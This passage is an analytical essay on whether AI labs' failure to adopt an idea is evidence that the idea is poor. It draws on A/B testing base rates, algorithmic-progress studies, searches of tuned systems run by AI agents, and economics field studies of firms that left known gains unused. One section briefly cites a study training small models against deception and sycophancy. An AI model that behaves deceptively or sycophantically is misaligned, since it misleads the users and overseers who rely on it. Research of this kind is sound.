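Technology companies have far more experience checking ideas than AI researchers do. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its product to a random group of users and the old version to another group. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on these tests, reports that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run thousands to tens of thousands of them a year. Kohavi, a specialist in these tests, collected the following success rates (2022). The last column gives the chance that an apparent success is false.

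| Source | Ideas that succeed | Apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22% |

At Microsoft, a third of the ideas tested helped, a third made no clear difference and a third did harm, according to Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016). The success rate at Airbnb's search team was even lower, at 8%. The teams had built all these features because they expected them to work.

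The last column follows from Bayes' theorem if a useless idea has a 2.5% chance of looking like a success and a useful one has an 80% chance. With a 10% success rate, 100 of every 1,000 ideas are useful. Of those, 80 would pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so about 22% of the passes would be false. By the same arithmetic, an encouraging result from a small AI experiment is more likely to be a fluke when the base rate is lower.

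These figures show that insiders with good data and a strong motive are wrong about most of their own ideas. They are also evidence against the view that capable companies have already found everything useful, since a company that runs 10,000 tests a year with a 10% success rate finds roughly 1,000 improvements it was not using before. But changing a website is not much like changing how a model learns, and some of the figures are old. *Designing AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth*, by GrowthBook, a company that sells testing software, traces them to publications going back to 2006.

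### A few changes account for most of the progress

Success rates don't distinguish small gains from large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods had reduced the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible by removing them from small models and measuring the loss of efficiency.

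Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes tested, including the Transformer, made the smallest models 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so several improvements may help much less in combination than a lab would expect from testing each one alone.

The researchers traced most of the remaining progress to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. The larger was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer. The other was a better division of computing power between model size and training data. At 2023 computing budgets, they estimated the gain from the first at a factor of 352 and from the second at a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for.

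That percentage depends on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The 2024 study attributed only about 20% of the total gain to the Transformer, compared with 72% here. Better training text may explain more of the gain than either estimate allows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the improvement came from data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares models and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and finds larger gains from the text, though it cautions against concluding that work on models mattered little. If most of the progress did come from data, the success rate of changes to the Transformer is a poor guide to whether proposals about training text will work.

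Small tests are good at weeding out the many ideas that bring small, steady gains or none, but they are much worse at spotting the rare idea that matters most at full scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, was 7.9 times at one level of performance and 29 times at a better one, so a researcher who stopped at the first would have greatly underestimated it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better.

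### Changes that failed the test and work in labs

Two of the changes that did badly in Tencent's tests appear, in some form, in models that labs have released. Both alter the residual connections, which in an ordinary Transformer add each layer's output to a running total that the next layer reads.

Hyper-connections replace the single running total with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. If X stands for the running totals and F for the layer, the update is

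new X = B × X + C × F(A × X)

A selects what the layer reads, C spreads the layer's output across the totals, and B mixes the old totals with one another. In a deep model, the layers' B matrices multiply together, which can make the numbers grow out of control.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) solved this in *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper, by restricting the matrix B so that it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the mixing stays stable however many layers there are. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms that the lab's V4 models use the restricted version.

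The Tencent result does not contradict DeepSeek's choice. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified form with two running totals and without the A and B mixing, because their shared software did not give them access to each layer's input. Their study therefore shows that the simplified form fails, but provides little evidence about the original method and less about DeepSeek's.

The evidence on attention residuals is mixed. This method, from the team behind the Kimi models, replaces the plain running total of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted average, and the model learns the weighting. It lowered accuracy by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion weights and by 6.7 at 3 billion. But the Kimi team had reported benefits in a much larger model, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and the Russian company Yandex uses the method in a model with 80 billion weights. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*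 (2026), Yandex compared designs by training each on 2 trillion tokens, almost 90 times as many as in the Tencent runs.

One known difference is in the starting weights. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version that starts by giving every earlier layer equal weight, whereas the Tencent version started from small random values. But the Tencent formula also scales those values down so far that the starting weights would differ by only a few per cent, which seems too little to lower the score by six points. The length of training, the size of the model and the optimizer are more likely explanations, but the Tencent and Yandex models differ in all three, so comparing them can't separate the effects.

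HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion weights may not be final either. In some of their Hyperball experiments, Wen and colleagues trained models up to 512 layers deep using a variant of HybridNorm combined with QK-Norm, whereas the Tencent model that diverged had 28 layers. This shows that depth alone need not make HybridNorm diverge, but the deep models were extremely narrow, so they don't prove that it would work in a large model.

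Researchers disagree about whether a fair test should tune the settings for each method. Fedus and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should work without special settings, so they kept the settings fixed. Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers need very different settings. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. A lab deciding whether to adopt a method can tune it first, so the success rate after tuning is more relevant to the lab. The rate with fixed settings is more useful to a researcher who can do only one or two runs.

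Labs can also misread their own results if they look only at loss. In the Tencent test, the final loss with sigmoid attention, which replaces the usual formula for dividing attention between tokens, was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but accuracy was 16 points lower. Yandex found that loss on unseen text did not reliably predict how models would rank on its benchmarks.

### Why a low success rate is not evidence from non-use

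The controlled tests measure how often published ideas work. To judge how strongly a lab's non-use counts against an idea, we would also need to know how often labs use ideas that work and how often they use ideas that don't.

Suppose that learning that labs don't use an idea multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.47, the figure for a cheap and highly visible training trick. Under a strict reading of the Tencent results, the chance that the idea is good falls from 5% to about 2.4%. Under a lenient reading, it falls from 37% to about 22%. The choice of reading therefore changes the answer far more than the labs' non-use does.

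The two kinds of evidence can also get mixed in the research. Fedus and colleagues support their conclusion partly by noting that few of the changes had been widely adopted, and they reason that changes which worked everywhere would have spread further. This is an argument from non-use, so anyone who takes a base rate from their conclusion and then lowers it for non-use counts non-use twice. The experimental results alone don't have this problem, but they cover both ideas that labs were using and ideas that they weren't.

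A study that separated the two would list which ideas labs were using on a given date, test the used and unused ideas under the same conditions, and compare their success rates. The list would be the hardest part to get right, because any idea a lab used in secret would be listed as unused.

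## Searches that found gains left in well-tuned systems

The controlled tests started from published ideas. Researchers can also start from a system that skilled people have already tuned and search it for improvements. If labs had used every good idea within reach, a cheap new search of their systems should find little. Since 2025 several groups have run such searches with AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. Most found improvements, but some of the systems had been tuned much better than others.

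### Google's data centres and chips

Google searched for improvements to systems that it already ran at very large scale and had strong reasons to make efficient. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the search program, which uses language models to generate changes to code. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

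AlphaEvolve produced a simple scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power on average. AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a short program that performs one basic operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. It found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

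Those two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Tuning such a kernel used to take experts weeks, according to Google DeepMind, and now takes days of automated experiments. Engineers may have left it alone because they had better uses for those weeks. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step, by up to 32.5%, by changing low-level chip instructions. Compilers, the programs that translate code for the chip, have usually optimized these instructions heavily already, so engineers assumed there was little left to gain and rarely changed them.

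Google had been using the Borg rule for over a year before announcing it. An outsider who argued during that year that the idea must be bad because Google wasn't using it would have been wrong, since the rule was already running in every Google data centre.

Such searches have since become routine. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers built one of the system's circuit designs into the next generation of Google's AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, after a similar effort by people had taken months. With the system, the delivery company FM Logistic found routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones, which were already heavily optimized.

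Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, lists these successes without saying how many searches failed. It did report overall results for mathematics. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%, so it usually found nothing better than what experts already had.

### A public race to train a small model

The modded-nanogpt speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It grew out of code that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in 2024, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes to reach that loss. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next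 three months, even though the code already contained more than a dozen optimizations and an onlooker could reasonably have thought the easy gains were gone. By March 2026 the record was about 1 minute 26 seconds.

Altogether, 36 people had set 77 records and made training 31 times faster. Most of the speedup came from existing ideas. One contestant, for example, gained 30% by switching to a newly released attention library. Ideas taken unchanged from papers and software libraries account for a factor of about 6.7, ideas that contestants adapted for a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest for a factor of only 1.6. Labs may well have had equivalents of many of these changes already, so the total speedup is weak evidence of what they had missed.

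The invented ideas are more informative. Muon, the optimizer that did only modestly well in controlled tests at 1.2 billion weights, came from an early record in this contest, and the Chinese labs behind Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later trained large models with it. New ideas also became more common as the contest went on, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of those after January 2025. Contestants were still missing simple things too. An AI agent found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of the attention settings, which people had overlooked for months.

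In a separate track of the contest, entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the winner is whoever needs the fewest training steps. The company Prime Intellect let two AI agents work on this track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of chip time, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. It tuned and combined known methods, many of them from other contestants' public entries. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

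The agents also rejected ideas too quickly. They often tried a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, and Prime Intellect thinks this led them to abandon promising methods. One was the optimizer SOAP. The agents dropped it in the first round, but the record-setting code from the last round uses it for some of the weights. An outsider who knew only that the agents had rejected SOAP early in a search of 10,000 runs would have wrongly concluded that it didn't help.

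### Two days on Karpathy's own code

Karpathy ran a similar search, called autoresearch, on training code that he thought he had already tuned fairly well by hand. An agent changed the code, trained a small model for up to five minutes, and kept the change if the score improved. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, though still a small one by labs' standards. Its training time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the newsletter The AI Corner.

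Little of this required new ideas. One fault was a missing multiplier, which made the model spread its attention too thinly. Garry's List shows the changes from a shorter run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83. Most adjusted settings, such as by halving the batch size or raising the learning rate for one part of the model. An agent that keeps every change with a better score will also keep some that scored better by luck, so the saving on the larger model is better evidence than the count of 20.

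Only about 3% of the 700 experiments led to an improvement. A person working by hand would probably have given up long before the end. Karpathy, who knew the code better than anyone, had stopped while an 11% improvement was still available.

### AI agents and 28 alignment researchers

Safety training is harder to search for improvements because most safety proposals have no score that an agent can check within minutes. Some failures do have such a score, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of them, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

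For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and saw the scores before trying again. The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, and the researchers chose them because they had plenty of room to improve. Nobody had tuned them hard against these failures, so the gains are not surprising.

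Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had at most eight hours and never saw a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison.

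The check that models had kept their general abilities could also miss a drop of more than 10 points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

As in the speedrun, the agents relied heavily on published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed a single approach from 2023. The agents added a great deal of testing, at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour the project paid its human researchers.

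In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 came close with only about 2,400 examples, which may point to a more efficient method, but it found nothing that beat Anthropic's existing method.

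### An algorithm that nobody had found

Theoretical computer scientists use a version of the argument from non-use. When many capable people have failed to find a fast algorithm, others start to believe that none exists. In October 2026, one of the best-known beliefs of this kind turned out to be false.

The belief concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves three of the variables. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under the hypothesis, better algorithms could lower the constant in the exponent, but never to zero.

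An internal OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time is roughly

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant K. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn however small c is. Anthropic found a similar result independently. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), says that a Claude model produced the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

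OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26. Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow linked to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that within about a month of the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively and, like O'Donnell and Kintali, already knew that the hypothesis was false, which makes a proof much easier to look for. Still, a short elementary proof suggests that researchers had lacked the right idea more than advanced tools.

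Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog with Fortnow, had drafted a note two years earlier on why people believed several such hypotheses. He published it unchanged in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first reason for each hypothesis was that lots of people had worked on the problem without success, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. The note covered the Exponential Time Hypothesis and hypotheses about 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP, which asks for the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. AI systems refuted all three hypotheses within about a month. They also proved a fourth that Gasarch believed, the Unique Games Conjecture, so he scored himself one out of four.

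That score exaggerates how often such beliefs are wrong, because the false ones tend to get settled first. One fast algorithm refutes a claim that none exists, while proving the claim requires ruling out every possible algorithm.

The number of people who had "worked on" the hypothesis was also a poor measure of how hard anyone had tried to refute it. According to Fortnow, researchers studied it because it implied that many other problems were hard. Someone who assumes a hypothesis to derive its consequences isn't looking for a counterexample, just as a lab that assumes a method won't work isn't testing it.

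Failed searches are stronger evidence when they are numerous and separate. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow still believes that P ≠ NP, which means that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time. This claim is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a refutation of that hypothesis would not refute it. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to 3-SAT in this respect, and people in many fields have tried to solve them for their own purposes. A fast method for any one of them would have given a fast method for all. By contrast, 3SUM has only 15 to 20 equivalents by Gasarch's count.

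None of the refutations uncovered a useful algorithm that people had overlooked. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the new 3-SAT method, even in the faster version in the paper, does nothing cleverer than try every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method will never beat the standard one in practical 3-SAT software. The 3SUM algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n^2, which would save about 2% on a list of a trillion numbers, even if each step were as quick as before.

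The fact that nobody had found a faster algorithm was poor evidence that none existed, but it is still good evidence that no simple, practical one did. People had been trying for decades to solve real 3-SAT problems quickly, and anyone who succeeded would have noticed at once. They had much less reason to look for a method that helps only on impossibly large inputs. Labs are in a similar position with training methods that help only at full scale, except that full-scale tests are expensive rather than impossible.

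### Small gains and hobby projects

Most of the gains in these results were small, so a defender of the argument from non-use can still reasonably doubt a method that promises to halve the cost of training. Google saved 1% of its training time and 0.7% of its computing power, and Prime Intellect's agents saved 2% of their steps. But the argument is a poor reason to dismiss modest improvements, since the searches kept finding them. Modest improvements can also add up, as in the speedrun, where a 31-fold gain came from 77 records that made training about 4.6% faster on average.

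Another fair objection is that a hobby project differs from a lab's system. Karpathy's code was one person's work, the speedrun began from a slow baseline, and Chen and colleagues chose models with obvious faults. That leaves two searches of labs' own systems. AlphaEvolve found real savings in Google's systems, nearly all in engineering problems where solutions could be scored quickly and exactly. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to beat Anthropic's alignment training. Neither search covered larger pretraining choices, such as model design or the mix of text, where tests take longer and results are harder to interpret.

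### When labs can search cheaply too

If agents can search this cheaply, labs can use them too, and an idea that stays unused after such a search has failed a real test. The argument that labs would already use a good idea should therefore get stronger over time. An earlier Anthropic experiment with automated researchers cost $22 per agent-hour, including model training. Google has sold AlphaEvolve to any business that wants it since July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria.

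In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls deciding that 2.25 might be the best possible exponent if "a long time" passed without improvement. Half in jest, he shortened "a long time" to 23 or perhaps 35 days because of current AI. OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is the best possible.

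The five-step formula shows how far this effect could go. Suppose labs' agents now think of every good idea and test it properly, so those two steps each have a probability of 1. The other made-up inputs are the same as in the earlier worked cases, including the 10% chance that each idea is good to begin with.

| Chance that an unused idea is good | Earlier inputs | Every idea thought of and tested |
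|---|---|---|
| Cheap training trick | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same trick, mostly hidden | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| Costly safety measure | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Only the visible training trick changes much. Perfect search would not show outsiders what a lab is using, or make a lab adopt a safety measure that costs more than its managers want to pay.

Labs are also still some way from testing everything. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Those models usually matched or beat skilled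 people at coding and optimization. Agents can now do much of this searching, but they could do very little of it two years ago. If labs ignored an idea in 2023 and nobody has returned to it since, its neglect is no evidence of how it would fare in an automated search.

If agents were already clearing a large backlog of good ideas, a lab's progress should have sped up. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own had not, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The backlog may have been small, or the agents may not have got to most of it. The 88% figure makes the second explanation more plausible. Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer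 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the October report may already be out of date.

The argument is also less necessary when an idea is easy to test. Someone who believes in a change whose effect shows up in small models can have an agent test it for a couple of days, as Karpathy did, and learn more than they could from the labs' silence.

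## Field studies of firms that left known gains unused

AI agents have found improvements that skilled engineers missed, but their searches do not show why the engineers missed them. Economists have studied why organisations fail to use practices they could have gained from. In most cases, the economists could tell whether the organisation had overlooked the idea, refused to try it, or tried it and then carried on as before.

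### Seaweed farmers who ignored pod size

In the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for 18 years on average. Nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size.

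The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, they sorted the farmer's usual pods into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. The median farmer in this group could expect about 7% more income from always using the best of the three sizes. In the other 52 trials, which covered a wider range of sizes, the median expected gain was 38%. Both figures are predictions based on trial yields and past prices, as nobody measured the farmers' later incomes. The farmers did much better at choosing the distance between pods, which they did pay attention to. The best distance for 80% of them was 15 centimetres, and most were already using it.

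The farmers cut pods of very different sizes, so every season produced evidence about pod size. They also watched or helped as the researchers planted and weighed the trial pods, but afterwards they didn't significantly change the size they used. They changed only after the researchers gave each farmer a table of results from his own plot. Their pods then became about 7 grams heavier, relative to a control group whose pods weighed about 95 grams. That increase is only weakly significant on its own, but the difference between the farmers' responses before and after they saw the table is much clearer.

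Hanna and colleagues explain this by the effort that attention takes. A farmer who wrongly believes that pod size is unimportant doesn't keep track of it, so he never sees the evidence that would correct him. The resulting loss can be far larger than the effort he saves. In their model, the chance that someone starts out dismissing at least one choice that matters is

1 − (pq + 1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of choices, p is the chance that any one of them matters, and q is the chance that the person expects it to. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.9, the chance of dismissing something important is about 10% with 10 choices and 63% with 100.

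The researchers expect people to overlook a choice more often when its effects are noisy or when nobody records it. Experience can also mislead people. Farmers in northern India who had switched from bullocks to tractors put blankets over the engines in cold weather, which can make an engine overheat. They may have been treating the tractors as they had treated their bullocks.

### Textile mills that saw no need for help

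Economists have long made a similar argument about management. If a practice such as quality control were profitable, competition would have driven out the firms that lacked it. On this view, a mill without quality control is probably right not to have it, perhaps because low wages make defects cheap to repair.

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does management matter?*, tested this view on Indian textile firms. Their sample was small, with 28 plants in 17 firms, but the firms were large, averaging about 270 employees. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. At randomly chosen plants, they stayed four more months to help introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording why machines broke down and keeping the factory floor tidy. Productivity at these plants rose 17% in the first year compared with the others. Innovation Growth Lab puts the extra profit at about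 $325,000 a year, more than the roughly $250,000 that the consulting would have cost at commercial rates.

Many of the firms had never heard of some of the practices, or did not believe they would help. According to Bloom and colleagues, many said they did not need quality control because their quality was as good as other local firms'. These firms were treating their neighbours' behaviour as evidence, although the neighbours had not tested the practice either. The researchers had offered free consulting to 66 firms, and only 17 accepted. Those that refused mostly said they needed no help or that it would take too much of their managers' time. Some may also have worried about outsiders finding tax irregularities.

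Plants that received only the first month of consulting, which diagnosed their problems, typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily meetings about quality. Competition did not remove the badly managed firms, because better firms had too little managers' time to grow and take their business.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years later the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Firms often said this was because managers had left or directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

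### Workers who would lose from an improvement

A firm's owner may want an improvement that the employees have reason to resist. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with soccer ball producers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers invented a way of cutting the material that wastes less of it, and gave the technique to randomly chosen firms. Nearly every firm stood to gain, but after 15 months few were using it.

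The researchers suspected that the cause was how firms paid their workers. Cutters and printers typically earn a fixed amount per piece, so they gain nothing from saving material, and the new technique slows them down at first. The cutters an owner would ask about the technique therefore expect to lose money if the firm adopts it.

To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues returned to the firms that had received the technique. They offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use it. This payment, small for the firm, significantly increased adoption. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* adds that the researchers found no such relationship between adoption and staff or manager ability, firm size or product quality. However, workers had to demonstrate the technique to the owner to earn the payment, so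 some of the effect may have come from better information rather than from the money.

### Cities that ran trials and ignored the results

Some organisations test an idea, find that it works and still don't use it. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, ran randomised trials with American cities. In a typical trial, a city might send some residents its usual letter about an unpaid fine and others a simpler version. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, asked the 30 cities behind 73 such trials what they had sent out since the trials.

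The cities adopted only 20 of the 73 new messages (27%), even though the messages were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the cities had usually settled legal and political objections before the trial began. Whether a message had worked made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the rest.

DellaVigna and colleagues followed up the failures as well as the successes, so we can use their figures to estimate how much non-use tells us about whether an idea worked, once an organisation has tested it. Cities left unused 23 of the 33 messages with a significant benefit (70%) and 30 of the other 40 (75%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.93, so learning that a city did not use a message would lower the chance that the message had worked from 45% to 43%.

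The size of the benefit may affect adoption more than its statistical significance does. Cities adopted 38% of the messages in the third of trials with the largest effects, compared with 17% in the third with the smallest. The likelihood ratio for non-adoption is therefore about 0.75 (62% divided by 83%), although the difference could be due to chance.

Whether the city had already been sending that kind of message was a much better predictor. When the trial changed an existing message, cities kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases, or 67%. When the trial introduced a new message, they kept it in only 6 of 52 cases, or 12%. The gap was 55 percentage points, while researchers and other forecasters had expected 11.

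The researchers attribute the gap to organisational inertia. Staff can put better wording into a letter that already goes out every month, but somebody has to set up a new letter and keep sending it. Printing and postage do not explain the gap, which was just as wide for online messages. Differences between cities do not explain it either, because it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. City employees said that priority from decision-makers would help most, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful options. By leaving effective messages unused, the cities got only about a third of the improvement they could have had.

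The comparison table in the same paper shows low adoption in private firms too. Among the Pakistani soccer-ball producers, 14% adopted the new technique, with adoption defined as making more than 1,000 balls with it. At a US car rental firm, none of the ten sites adopted prices that varied with the age of the car.

### Football coaches on fourth down

Unlike cities, National Football League teams have rivals that can punish them for ignoring evidence. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it succeeds, it earns a new first down, which gives it four more attempts. On fourth down, teams usually kick, either to send the ball far from their own end or to try for three points. If a team tries for the remaining yards and fails, its opponents get the ball where the play ended.

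Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used this decision to test the view that competition makes firms choose what is best for them. An earlier version, *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?*, used records of nearly every regular-season game from 1998 to 2000. Romer estimated how many points it is worth to have the ball at each place on the field, taking into account what tends to happen next. If V is the value of a position and p is the chance of gaining the yards, a team should go for it when

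p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(failure) > V(kick)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that having the ball at midfield is worth 2 points to a team, the opponents having it there is worth −2, and kicking it away is worth −0.2. The team should then go for it if its chance of success is above 45%.

Romer found that teams kicked far too often on fourth down. The article *strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view* quotes his advice that a team at midfield should usually go for it with five yards or less to gain. Even 90 yards from scoring, a team should go for it with three yards or less to gain. Early in the game, teams almost always kicked instead.

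Teams may go for it mainly when their chances are unusually good, which would make the strategy look better than it is. *What was lost?* reduced this problem by matching teams that went for it with similar teams that did not. Using 13 years of data, it estimated that a better strategy would have added about 0.4 wins per team per 16-game season.

Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) suggests that coaches were protecting their jobs. People can blame a coach for a failed attempt, but when the team kicks they never see the first down it might have made. This guess is plausible, but Romer's figures do not test it.

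Accounts differ on how quickly teams responded. According to a 2004 post on Marginal Revolution, Romer's work had already influenced the professional game. In a 2006 ESPN article, the writer Michael Lewis cited football as an industry that resists useful ideas, because coaches were still kicking more than four years after Romer's paper went online. Teams began to go for it much more often only in the late 2010s, more than 15 years after the paper's first version appeared.

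### How much of this applies to AI labs

These studies show that such failures happen but not how common they are, because economists have more reason to write about a firm that wastes money than about one with nothing left to gain. The study of cities is a partial exception, because it followed nearly all of one organisation's trials in those cities. The table sorts the failures by the five steps from a good idea to visible use and suggests what each might look like in a lab.

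| Study | Step that failed | Possible equivalent in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Thinking of the idea, then recognising the result | A training setting that nobody varies on purpose |
| Bloom and colleagues | Thinking of the idea, then testing it | A method that each lab skips because its rivals do |
| Atkin and colleagues | Adoption | A change that slows one team and benefits another |
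| DellaVigna and colleagues | Adoption | A successful trial that would need a new stage of training |
| Romer | Adoption | A large training run whose failure a manager would have to explain |

The textile mills resemble labs least. Their owners often hadn't heard of practices that were standard abroad, and well-run competitors could not expand fast enough to threaten them. Lab researchers, by contrast, follow the published literature closely, and customers can switch to a better model quickly. The seaweed farmers also differ from labs in some ways, since labs automatically record much of what happens in training. But a training run involves far more choices than a seaweed plot, and people don't always examine what they record, as the overlooked attention setting in the nanogpt speedrun showed.

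Football teams are the closest match to AI labs in competition, skilled staff and good data, yet they passed up wins for years. Labs have one large advantage, which is that they can repeat a small training run until luck evens out. A coach learns little from a single fourth-down attempt, because good decisions often fail and bad ones often work. But a manager deciding on a full-scale training run is in much the same position as the coach, with few attempts and an obvious failure if one goes wrong.

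Of the organizations studied, cities have the procedure most like a lab's, since both run a trial, discuss the results and decide what to do. Labs probably adopt clear performance gains more often than the cities' rate of 27%, because labs have rivals and cities don't. The difference in adoption between changing an existing routine and starting a new one is more likely to apply to labs. Changing the learning rate is like rewording a letter that already goes out, while alignment pretraining is more like starting a new letter, because somebody has to write and maintain the extra text.

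This difference can matter a great deal for the argument from non-use. If a lab adopts 90% of the good ideas it recognises, as in the earlier example of a cheap, visible training trick, non-use lowers the chance that the trick is good from 10% to 4.9%. If the lab adopts 67%, the cities' rate for existing messages, the chance falls only to 6.4%. If it adopts 12%, their rate for new messages, the chance falls only to 9.7%.

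Copying between rivals should correct some of these mistakes, but it was slow even where rivals could see everything. Football teams play on television, and the Indian mills had nine years to learn from one another. An article in Asterisk describes research attributing much of the decline in competition in the American economy to lagging firms' failure to catch up with the leaders. Methods probably spread faster between AI labs, because researchers change employers and publish some of their work. But copying can spread a good idea only after at least one lab has started using it.

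## Methods that were adopted late, and why

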